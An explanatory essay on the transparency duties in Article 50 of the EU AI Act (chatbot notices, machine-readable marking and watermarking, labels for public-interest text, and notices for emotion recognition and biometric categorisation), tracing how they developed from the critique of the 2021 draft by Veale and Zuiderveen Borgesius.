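# Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius on the EU AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes

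## The draft AI Act and the 2021 paper

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns systems that could injure people or damage their rights, but Article 50 only requires companies and public bodies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical traits, and when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. These duties began as Article 52 of a draft that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 21 April 2021.

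That July, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) published *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis of the proposal, in *Computer Law Review International* (volume 22, issue 4). Fifteen of its 110 numbered paragraphs deal with Article 52. Michael Veale was then Lecturer in Digital Rights and Regulation at University College London, and his interests ranged from data protection law to machine learning. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius was a professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands, where he worked on privacy, discrimination and human rights in relation to new technologies.

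### Four levels of risk

The Commission built its draft on product safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the wording to a 2008 EU decision that set a common pattern for product rules. Lifts, toys and medical devices fall under rules of this type. The manufacturer checks its product against the legal requirements, sometimes with an outside certifier. It then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the EU.

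The Commission added to this a ranking by risk, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius adapt into four levels. Title II banned a few practices as unacceptable: two kinds of manipulation, "social scoring" by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by the police in public places. Title III covered high-risk systems, meaning AI in already regulated products and AI for listed uses in eight areas such as hiring, education, policing and border control. Title IV, which contained only Article 52, covered limited-risk systems. For everything else, the draft only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

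Title III imposed much heavier duties than Title IV. Under Title III, the provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, meet standards for training data, write extensive technical documentation, keep logs and build in human oversight. Article 52, in Title IV, required only a notice, with no assessment before sale and no entry in the public database that the Commission planned for high-risk systems.

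"Limited risk" is slightly misleading, though, because the levels could overlap. The Article 52 duties applied to every AI system that met their criteria, whatever else the draft required of it. A program that interviewed job applicants by chat could be high-risk because of its use in hiring and also have to notify applicants that they were talking to a machine.

### Who counts as what

Suppose a clothes shop buys a camera system that estimates the age of people who stop at its window, so that a screen can show them suitable advertisements. The company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the *provider*. The shop is the *deployer*, because it uses the system under its own authority. The 2021 draft called the shop the "user", which was a confusing choice because most readers would take the user of a chatbot to be the person typing into it. The draft had no term for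 that person or for the people at the shop window. Someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, and was not a "user" under the draft either.

The *market surveillance authority* is the national body that checks whether the company and the shop obey the law. EU product law already relies on such authorities for ordinary goods, and they are typically government departments or regulatory agencies. They can demand information, impose penalties and have a product withdrawn from sale. (Since July 2026 the Commission's own AI Office has had this job for some systems, including many whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model.)

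The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), its non-binding interpretation of Article 50, address several cases less clear than the shop's. Having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, and does not require technical control. So the shop is a deployer even if the camera company runs all the software remotely. The shop's sales staff are not separate deployers, because they act on instructions. If the shop hires an advertising agency and lets it decide whether and how to use AI, the shop is not a deployer of the agency's tools. An online platform that only carries content made by others is not a deployer either.

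One organisation can be both provider and deployer, such as a retail chain whose engineers build a chatbot for its own website under its own name. A firm that buys a generative system, retrains it on new data and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, while the original company stays responsible for the old one. A provider that sells in the EU is covered even if it is based elsewhere. A foreign deployer is also covered if it foresees that the system's output will be used in the EU, for instance because it posts a deepfake on the open internet.

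### The three duties in Article 52

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius count three duties in the draft, one on providers and two on users.

The provider's duty applied to systems intended to interact with people, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call "bots". The provider had to design the system so that people would learn they were interacting with AI, but did not have to tell them directly. No notice was necessary where the context made this obvious, or where the law authorised the system for preventing crime. The second exception did not cover systems that the public used to report crimes.

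The draft required users of emotion recognition systems, which infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, to tell the people exposed to them that the system was operating. The same duty applied to users of biometric categorisation systems, which use such data to assign people to groups. If a shop used a camera to guess the ages of passers-by, the shop, not the camera company, would have to notify them. The draft exempted categorisation that the law permits for crime prevention, but it had no exemption for emotion recognition.

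Users who generated or altered images, audio or video also had to disclose that the result was artificial if it appreciably resembled existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty did not cover written text, and the draft did not specify who should receive the disclosure. It exempted legally authorised crime prevention and uses necessary for freedom of expression or freedom of the arts and sciences.

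The final Act has four duties instead of three. Article 50 keeps the chatbot duty for providers and also requires them to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form. Deployers must still notify people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and must still label deepfakes. They must now label some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

### The authors' verdict

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it sensible for the draft Act to vary its requirements with the risk, ban some practices outright and set up a public database. But they saw the draft as a patchwork of 1980s product safety regulation, fundamental rights protection, surveillance law and consumer law, and doubted that the pieces worked together. They concluded that the transparency duties "either add little to existing law or raise more questions than answers".

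The complaint that the duties "add little" is aimed mainly at the notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, since the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already required organisations to tell people how they use their personal data. The separate complaint about unanswered questions was mostly practical, such as who the provider of a chatbot is when its text comes from another company's model, or how a product safety regulator is supposed to find an unlabelled deepfake. Unclear duties are a bigger problem than redundant ones, particularly if nobody can easily fix them, because a redundant duty does little harm unless it creates the impression that a notice is all the practice needs.

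Article 52 looked hard to fix. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the Commission "has no powers to alter Title IV", which contained the article. Under Title III, by contrast, it could add new uses within the eight high-risk areas, provided neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objected. National parliaments could not be relied on to fill the gaps either. The draft was meant to harmonise the rules across the EU, and where EU law harmonises a subject completely, member states cannot add stricter rules of their own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it uncertain whether France could even keep its existing transparency rules for algorithms in the public sector. Article 50(6) of the final Act deals with much of the problem with national rules by leaving intact other transparency duties that national law places on deployers.

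### From draft to law

The proposal took a little over three years to become law, and the transparency duties began to apply two years later. The dates below from December 2022 to July 2024 come from europeansources.info. The first version of the guidelines is the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
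| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach an informal agreement |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, approves the text |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
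| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 8 May 2026 | The Commission publishes draft guidelines on Article 50 |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission approves the content of the guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 starts to apply |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 started to apply. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output. It also postponed the core requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The notices, which the 2021 draft treated as the lighter regime, therefore began to apply at least sixteen months before the core high-risk requirements.

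### What the Commission can now do

Strictly speaking, the Commission still cannot alter these duties. Delegated acts allow the Commission to change or supplement parts of a law without going back to the legislature. The Act lists the provisions that give the Commission power to adopt them, and Article 50 is still not on the list after the European Union's 2026 amendments. The list does include an Article 52, but this is the final Act's article on general-purpose AI models, which is unrelated to the draft's Article 52. The duties grew to include written text because Parliament and the Council wrote that into the law.

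What the Commission has gained is a set of tools for steering how others apply the duties, and they are of very unequal strength.

Under Article 50(7), the Commission must first encourage and facilitate codes of practice on detecting, marking and labelling artificial content, then assess whether following them is adequate for compliance. Until July 2026 it could also approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure on how to carry out a law. The European Union removed that step because it considered the codes' legal effect limited. The codes create no presumption of conformity, whereas authorities presume that a provider who follows a technical standard for high-risk systems meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

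If the Commission finds a code inadequate, it may adopt an implementing act that sets common rules. According to *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have assessed the current code as adequate. The Commission therefore has no reason to adopt common rules for now. Such rules could cover only the marking of synthetic content and the labelling of deepfakes and text, not chatbots or emotion recognition.

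Periodic review covers all the duties but is slow. Article 112 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* requires the Commission to report on whether the list of systems in Article 50 needs amending, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. Parliament and the Council would then have to adopt any amendment as ordinary legislation.

That leaves guidelines, which Article 96 obliges the Commission to write and which also cover every duty in Article 50. Their formal adoption remains unconfirmed. In the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the Commission approved only the content. It would formally adopt the guidelines once all language versions were available, and they would apply only from then. The Commission's web page for the guidelines, last updated on 5 November 2026, describes them as adopted,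 but the only publication date it gives is 20 July, and it offers the text in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Romanian missing.

This probably doesn't matter much. The duties in Article 50 bind companies directly, with or without guidelines, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret them authoritatively. But member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they enforce the Act and its penalties, so a provider or deployer who ignores the July text is taking a risk. The text is also the most detailed account so far of what the Commission thinks the duties mean, and it includes individual examples.

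## Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot

Draft Article 52(1) required providers to ensure that people knew they were dealing with a chatbot, except where this was obvious or the chatbot was used for crime prevention. Police could run an undercover bot without revealing it, but members of the public reporting a crime to a police chatbot had to be told that it was one.

California already had a similar law, the Bolstering Online Transparency Act (BOT Act), which passed in 2018 and has been in force since July 2019. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that it instead binds the person who uses the bot. It prohibits using a bot to interact online with a Californian with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote, unless the user discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously. The Act defines a bot as an automated account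 whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the work of a person.

The Californian rule is narrower because whoever enforces it has to prove both an intention to mislead and a commercial or electoral purpose. A bot that only argues about football therefore falls outside it. The draft AI Act had neither condition and covered football bots as well as sales bots, but Article 52(1) placed no duty on the people running them.

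Enforcing a duty on the user may expose the person behind the account, as Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo pointed out in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). Suppose someone complains that an anonymous account attacking a mayor is an undisclosed bot. To find out, the authority has to identify whoever runs it. If a resident was typing the posts by hand, they lose their anonymity even though they broke no law.

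Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the draft "somewhat resolves" this objection. The authority would look for products on the market that broke the rules and deal with the companies selling them, so it would not need to know who was behind a given account. It could demand help from online intermediaries that facilitated the sale, but it was unclear whether it could demand help from the platform where the bot was used.

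The draft AI Act gave anonymous speakers some protection because it limited what authorities could enforce. An authority could check whether a chatbot on sale identified itself, but had no clear way to act on a suspicious account. The protection fails when the speaker is also the provider, as when someone builds their own bot.

### Who is the provider of a tweet?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius apply the draft Act to the example of someone who uses GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator, to write 280-character posts for Twitter. GPT-3 continues a prompt to whatever length the user wants. OpenAI offered it through an API, which lets other people's software send prompts directly to the model. OpenAI was not selling a Twitter bot, and its customer was not selling anything, so neither looks much like the chatbot vendor the Commission had in mind.

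If OpenAI is the provider, it has no obvious way to comply. It could make GPT-3 end every output with "#bot", but people also use the model for recipes and business letters, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that such a rule would be far from technology neutral. OpenAI could instead train the model to disclose itself convincingly, but they thought this technically daunting for a system with 175 billion parameters that could produce fake legislation as easily as a fake news article. If the customer is the provider, the duty falls on the speaker, which raises the unmasking problem again.

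Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius proposed to drop the distinction between user and provider and "think in hybrids", in the style of the "prosumer law" that scholars had long wanted for people who both consume and produce information. They gave the idea one sentence and did not work out who would owe which duty. It is also hard to reconcile with their previous paragraph. The provider duty spares anonymous speakers because users owe nothing under it, but an authority would have to be able to find a hybrid who owed a duty.

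Parliament and the Council kept the distinction. The European Commission answers the question about GPT-3 in its 2026 guidelines, which say that Article 50 covers AI systems but not a model on its own. The Commission only encourages companies that supply bare models to build in transparency measures. The provider is whoever turns the model into a system under their own name. That may be the company behind a chatbot app or the customer who connects a model to a Twitter account. It may also be a hobbyist, because the exemption for personal, non-professional use releases people only from the duties of deployers.

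### Direct interaction

Article 50(1) of the final Act keeps the draft's duty but adds the word "directly", so it applies only to systems intended to interact directly with people. This excludes most tweets. When a press officer asks a chatbot for a post and pastes it into Twitter, now X, the chatbot interacts with the officer, and its provider must make sure the officer knows it is a chatbot. The followers only read what another person has passed on, which the European Commission regards as mediated contact.

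The duty covers a bot that posts and answers people automatically. One message and one reply are enough, even if the bot starts the exchange. The provider is not exempt just because a human could have stepped in. A human must have properly reviewed the messages and sent them. It is less clear whether the duty covers an account that posts automatically but cannot respond to replies, because the Commission requires a capability for two-way exchange but also counts AI content that elicits a human response.

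The final Act also specifies that a provider can skip the notice if the bot's nature would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". According to the European Commission, this test draws on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider must work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people it did not design the system for, and then consider what an average member of that audience would notice.

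The Commission reads the exception so narrowly that few public chatbots could use it. There must be "almost no doubt left" that people are interacting with AI, and general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to the public and its potential users include children, elderly people or others to whom this is less obvious. The exception does cover coding assistants that only professional developers can use, diagnostic tools for trained health staff, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. It does not cover a helpdesk bot on a website or a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal, so both must identify themselves as AI.

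The Act refers to a reasonably well-informed person, but the Commission comes close to basing its standard on the least informed person likely to use the chatbot. A company could challenge that in court but would have little reason to, since a line of text at the top of a chat window costs almost nothing.

The disclosure must be plain. The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases. It does not consider it enough to include a clause in the terms and conditions, call the bot an "assistant" or state that "this system uses LLMs". Companion bots, services for children and chatbots that give financial or health advice will probably also need periodic reminders. Every provider must also make sure its system discloses what it is when someone asks.

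AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, are more difficult because the provider often cannot know whom they will contact. The Act has no separate category for them, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the European Commission considers the existing definition of an AI system sufficient. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people, the Commission wants it to design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. Agents should also identify themselves to the person instructing them, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation.

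The Commission also expects an agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The additional disclosure makes sense when the agent is concluding a contract. But a duty on providers was not supposed to require revealing who is using the system, and someone who sends an agent to ask an employer an awkward question may have good reason to stay anonymous.

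### Marks that readers cannot see

Article 50(2), which Parliament and the Council added, requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The mark is meant for software and is invisible to readers, so providers do not have to make a model end its tweets with "#bot".

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company marks plain text from its Claude models. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it could use either "overcast" or "grey", and it normally chooses using a random number. With watermarking, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random, but anyone with the key can check how closely a text matches the choices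 the key would have produced. A single match could easily be chance, but a long run of matches is strong evidence that the text is watermarked. The technique is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024.

A tweet is therefore about the worst text to watermark. A 280-character tweet has around 50 words, and facts or grammar dictate some of them. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), listed very short texts as an open question because marking would reduce their quality. The final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026), exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark above 200 tokens, the word fragments that models work with. According to Uuk, Kalina Bontcheva explained that 200 tokens are roughly 150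 words, about three times the length of the tweet.

The Code requires a second layer for images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, which is a digitally signed note in the file's metadata. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a provider that follows the Code can produce the tweet with no mark. If a user asks for thirty tweets at once, the text will be long enough to watermark, but each tweet will probably be too short for reliable detection once the user posts them separately.

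Providers that have not signed the Code are in a less certain position. The European Commission excludes short sequences of letters from Article 50(2), but its examples are text such as single words and image captions, not social media posts. These providers would probably have to argue that marking a tweet is not technically feasible, which is a limit under the Act.

Even with longer texts, an ordinary reader may learn nothing from the mark. The Act requires that people receive the information no later than when they are first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission takes this to mean when someone opens the detection tool to verify a text. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to offer such a tool, usually free of charge. But they let signatories restrict watermark detection for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and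 public authorities, because the results are less reliable.

Each key also works only for its own provider. Anthropic can estimate whether Claude helped to write a text, but if it finds no watermark, the author could be a human or another company's model. Light editing probably leaves the watermark detectable, but a complete rewrite removes it. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together. Until then, a reader who suspects that an article is AI-generated may have to try each company's tool in turn, if the companies give them access.

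### Are providers marking their output?

Many have at least promised to do so by signing the Code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI output carries a mark, since the list mixes the largest AI companies with many small firms. A provider that has not signed has to show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code.

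Older systems had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, but this extension did not cover the notice under Article 50(1), so existing chatbots had to identify themselves from August. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that providers who miss the December deadline risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises machine-readable marking at launch for every Claude model that reaches the EU market from 2 August 2026. In its August announcement, the company planned to add watermarks to older models over the following months. It also planned to apply them worldwide at first because it had no lasting way to limit them to one region, so the EU rule is changing text outside the EU too. Outsiders cannot easily check these company statements without a detection tool,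 which Anthropic was still preparing in August.

### Text on matters of public interest

The person or organisation posting the tweet may still need to add a visible label. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose that a text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Text of any length can count, provided it conveys some knowledge, opinion or fact. One of the European Commission's examples is a storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile. Public interest covers politics, health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. Advertisements generally fall outside it, unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability. A message to a small closed group does not count as published.

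The label is unnecessary if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. Under the European Commission's fairly demanding standard, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, including the facts. Correcting spelling or punctuation is not enough, and any substantive change by AI after the review cancels the exception. For example, a press officer who checks a tweet about a town council's decision against the minutes can post it without a label if the employer takes responsibility for it.

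There is a good argument for this exception. Readers of a storm warning mainly need to know that a competent person has checked it, and a newspaper that takes responsibility for an article is accountable for its errors, whoever drafted it. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether a missing label means that a human wrote the text, that a human checked it, or that the publisher broke the law.

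The table applies the rules to several tweets. None of them needs a watermark under the Code, because all are too short.

| Tweet | Chatbot notice to readers, Article 50(1) | Visible label, Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| A private person pastes in a chatbot's joke | No | No |
| A shop posts an AI-written advertisement for shoes | No | No |
| A weather institute posts an AI-written storm warning that nobody has checked | No | Yes |
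| A forecaster checks the same warning and the institute takes editorial responsibility | No | No |
| A company's bot posts unreviewed political news and answers replies by itself | Yes, to the people it interacts with | Yes |

The duty on public-interest text binds the speaker, as California's law does, so Lamo and Calo's objection applies here too. An authority would have to learn who runs an anonymous political account, and how that person writes, to establish whether its posts should have been labelled. Purely personal use by private individuals is exempt, but a freelance commentator who works under a pseudonym is covered. The exception for human review gives such a commentator only limited protection, because the European Commission expects the publisher to make the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. Naming a function, such as "the editor",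 is enough, but a commentator who will not publish even that has to label the posts.

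## Notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Draft Article 52(2) required notifying people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. For example, a shop's camera might rate a customer's face as happy or annoyed, or call-centre software might score a caller's voice for anger.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it hard to work out what the Commission wanted from this duty, given the overlap with the GDPR. If the Commission was thinking of systems that supposedly process no personal data, it was endorsing a disputed reading of the GDPR. Their most serious objection was that treating secrecy as the main problem risks making the practice itself look acceptable.

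### What the GDPR already required

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data from people must tell them, among other things, who it is, why it wants the data and its legal basis. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the draft AI Act was no more strongly worded, though perhaps the Commission wanted clear signs because few people read privacy policies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, already expected anyone operating cameras to state the purpose on a sign.

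A Hungarian case shows how the GDPR can apply to emotion recognition independently of the AI Act. Budapest Bank ran recordings of customer service calls through software that picked out keywords and estimated the speaker's emotional state. An employee reviewed the calls that suggested a problem, and the bank rang those customers back, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). The bank also used the results to rate its call staff's work, according to another law firm's summary, CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. It had not properly told callers about the emotion analysis.

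In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000). It also ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could make the practice comply with the GDPR, according to the authority's summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*. The legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the decision.

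The order to stop matters more here than the fine, because draft Article 52(2) only required a notice, and a bank could have complied by putting one on its phone line. The Hungarian authority also asked whether the bank was entitled to analyse the calls at all, and found that analysing every incoming call was disproportionate.

Still, the duty was not quite redundant. The GDPR requires a company to state its purpose, and a company can write "quality assurance" without mentioning that software is scoring the caller's voice. An authority may well find that inadequate, but it has to base that finding on the GDPR's general wording. Article 52(2) named the technique, which left companies less room to be vague.

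### Systems that supposedly process no personal data

Some developers say their systems analyse faces without processing personal data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of AVARD, a video analytics system for shops and digital signs from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute. The claim relies on an unpublished 2017 statement by the Bavarian data protection authority for the private sector. Other authorities and several scholars disagree with that statement, and some national case law contradicts it. A duty specifically for "anonymous" systems would have implied that the Bavarian authority was right.

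The draft's definitions rule out this interpretation. Article 3 defined both kinds of system as working "on the basis of their biometric data", meaning the data of the people concerned, and it defined biometric data as a type of personal data. A system that processed no personal data was therefore neither an emotion recognition system nor a biometric categorisation system, and its user did not have to notify anyone. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not mention this. This point removes their worry that the Commission was taking sides on the GDPR, but it strengthens their complaint about redundancy, because data protection law applied to every system the duty covered.

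The draft's definitions also left a gap, because they followed the GDPR in treating data as biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. A camera that analyses facial expressions but cannot distinguish between customers might process personal data and still fall outside Article 52(2). Parliament and the Council dropped the identification requirement from the AI Act's definition, so the final Act covers such a camera if the data are personal.

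It is often less clear than the vendor suggests whether the data are personal. Budapest Bank said its system stored no identifiable personal data. Lewis Silkin reports that the Hungarian authority disagreed because the bank could link each call's unique number to a customer.

The boundary may move again. Fazlioglu (2026) notes in *EU AI Act*, an overview of how the two laws interact, that a second omnibus, which could change the GDPR, is still going through the legislature. Under the Commission's original proposal from November 2025, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A vendor of "anonymous" analytics could then more easily argue that the GDPR does not apply. If that argument succeeded, the AI Act's notice duty would not apply either, because the AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of personal data.

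### Does emotion recognition work?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius say emotion recognition and biometric categorisation have "little-to-no scientific basis". Their main evidence is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on facial movements by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. It covers anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Barrett and her colleagues asked whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

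They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But angry people often don't scowl, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. The review therefore concluded that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile", and it reached the same conclusion about anger and sadness.

The review is strong evidence against using a camera to infer a customer's feelings from one facial expression, but weaker evidence against emotion recognition in general, because it covered faces and not voices or combinations of signals.

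Later research has mostly supported Barrett. In *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled the existing studies and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression, which means the feeling accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the expression.

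*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, offers more support for the idea that expressions have a common meaning. They used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tend to accompany similar situations in different parts of the world. However, they matched faces to situations, such as weddings and sporting events, and did not measure what anyone in the videos felt. The study therefore does not show that a shop could tell from a customer's face whether the customer is annoyed by its prices.

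The scientific objection also applies unevenly to biometric categorisation. The draft's definition covered categories from hair colour and age to sexual and political orientation. Software can typically estimate age from a photograph to within a few years, but guessing someone's politics from their face is much closer to the phrenology that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn about. The same notice duty applied to both, whether or not the system worked.

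Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius offer no evidence for the claim that a notice legitimises the practice, and a notice could easily do the opposite. A customer who sees a sign about emotion recognition can leave the shop, complain to an authority or tell a journalist, which they couldn't do if the camera were secret. The objection is more convincing as a criticism of what the draft left out, because it treated emotion recognition as high-risk when police, migration or border authorities used it to detect a person's emotional state, but required retailers only to put up a sign.

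### Bans, and a wider exception for the police

The EU's data protection bodies had already asked for much more. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it banned with narrow exceptions, such as for health and research. They also wanted to ban systems that use biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation.

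Parliament's June 2023 text would have banned emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. Elsewhere, deployers would have needed people's consent before processing their biometric and other personal data. Consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, and walking past a sign does not count, so this requirement would have ended most uses in shops.

The final Act has no such consent rule. Article 50(3) instead requires deployers to process the data under EU data protection law, which they already had to do.

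The ban survived for workplaces and education, in Article 5(1)(f). The Act's preamble justifies it partly by the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are close to the criteria Barrett and her colleagues used. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, which helps explain why the ban does not protect customers.

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The safety exception is a little odd, since a technique too unreliable for judging an employee's mood should not be relied on to prevent accidents. It may matter less in practice than it seems, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban never covered systems that detect drowsy pilots. Software for spotting burnout among staff remains banned, according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices.

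Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some categorisation in law enforcement. Sorting people by age or gender remains legal.

All emotion recognition that is not banned is now high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidance on this in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. A company cannot avoid the rules by saying that its software detects an "angry attitude" instead of an angry emotion. But assigning an age or gender to customers for personalised advertising is not high-risk. The notice is therefore still the AI Act's main requirement for a camera that guesses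 the age of people at a shop window.

The final Act protects people less than the draft did in one respect. The draft's exception for crime prevention covered only biometric categorisation, so police who used emotion recognition would have had to tell the person concerned. Parliament wanted to stop the police from using emotion recognition at all. The final Act allows them to use it and extends the exception to it, subject to safeguards for other people's rights.

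The exception is also looser than its counterparts elsewhere in Article 50. According to the European Commission, the police need an explicit law before they can, for example, run an undercover chatbot. For emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, general rules on police powers are enough if they permit the police to use the system without informing people. The Commission ties the exception to the powers of law enforcement authorities, so a supermarket that scans faces for would-be shoplifters probably cannot rely on it.

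### What the notice has to say

On the European Commission's reading, the deployer only has to tell people that they are exposed to an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system. It does not have to explain why it uses the system or what else the system does with the data. Data protection law already requires organisations to give people their reasons, so the newer notice contains less than the existing one. A deployer can combine the two notices.

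Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people "of the operation of the system", which is slightly ambiguous. The English version of *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says that deployers must tell people how the system operates. Such a notice would be much more useful, but the wording may only reflect the translation, as the rest of the guide closely follows the Commission.

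The final Act has stricter rules than the draft on how the notice is presented. The notice must be clear and distinguishable and, like the others in Article 50, must come no later than the first exposure. It can be written, spoken or shown as an icon. The European Commission gives the examples of a pop-up before a computer game that records the player's face, and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. Everyone exposed must be informed, including children. The duty also applies when the analysis happens later, so it would cover a bank that runs its software on recorded calls.

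Categorisation is excluded if it is only ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. An online shop whose app detects facial features so customers can try on glasses would not normally need a notice.

The European Commission shares Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's concern about legitimation, at least as a matter of law. A notice does not make a system's use lawful, nor does it legitimise intrusive or discriminatory uses that other rules prohibit. However, a shopper who sees an official-looking sign is unlikely to know that.

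More detailed guidance on the overlap with the GDPR is late. In October 2025 the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* confirmed that the Board was drafting joint guidelines with the Commission on how the AI Act and data protection law interact. In June 2026 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in *A view from Brussels* that it expected a first draft soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. There was still no sign of a published draft in early December 2026.

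### A shop that reads its customers' moods

Suppose the clothes shop with the age-guessing camera adds software that reads customers' moods as they look at price tags. The table covers the case where the system processes personal data.

| | Draft AI Act, 2021 | GDPR | AI Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the shop tell customers? | That the system is operating | Its purpose, its legal basis and their rights, among other things | That the system is operating |
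| May it read customers' moods? | Yes, with a notice | Only with a valid legal basis | Yes, with a notice |
| May it read its staff's moods? | Yes, with a notice | Only with a valid legal basis | No, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Must the maker show that the system is accurate? | No | No specific duty | Not yet |

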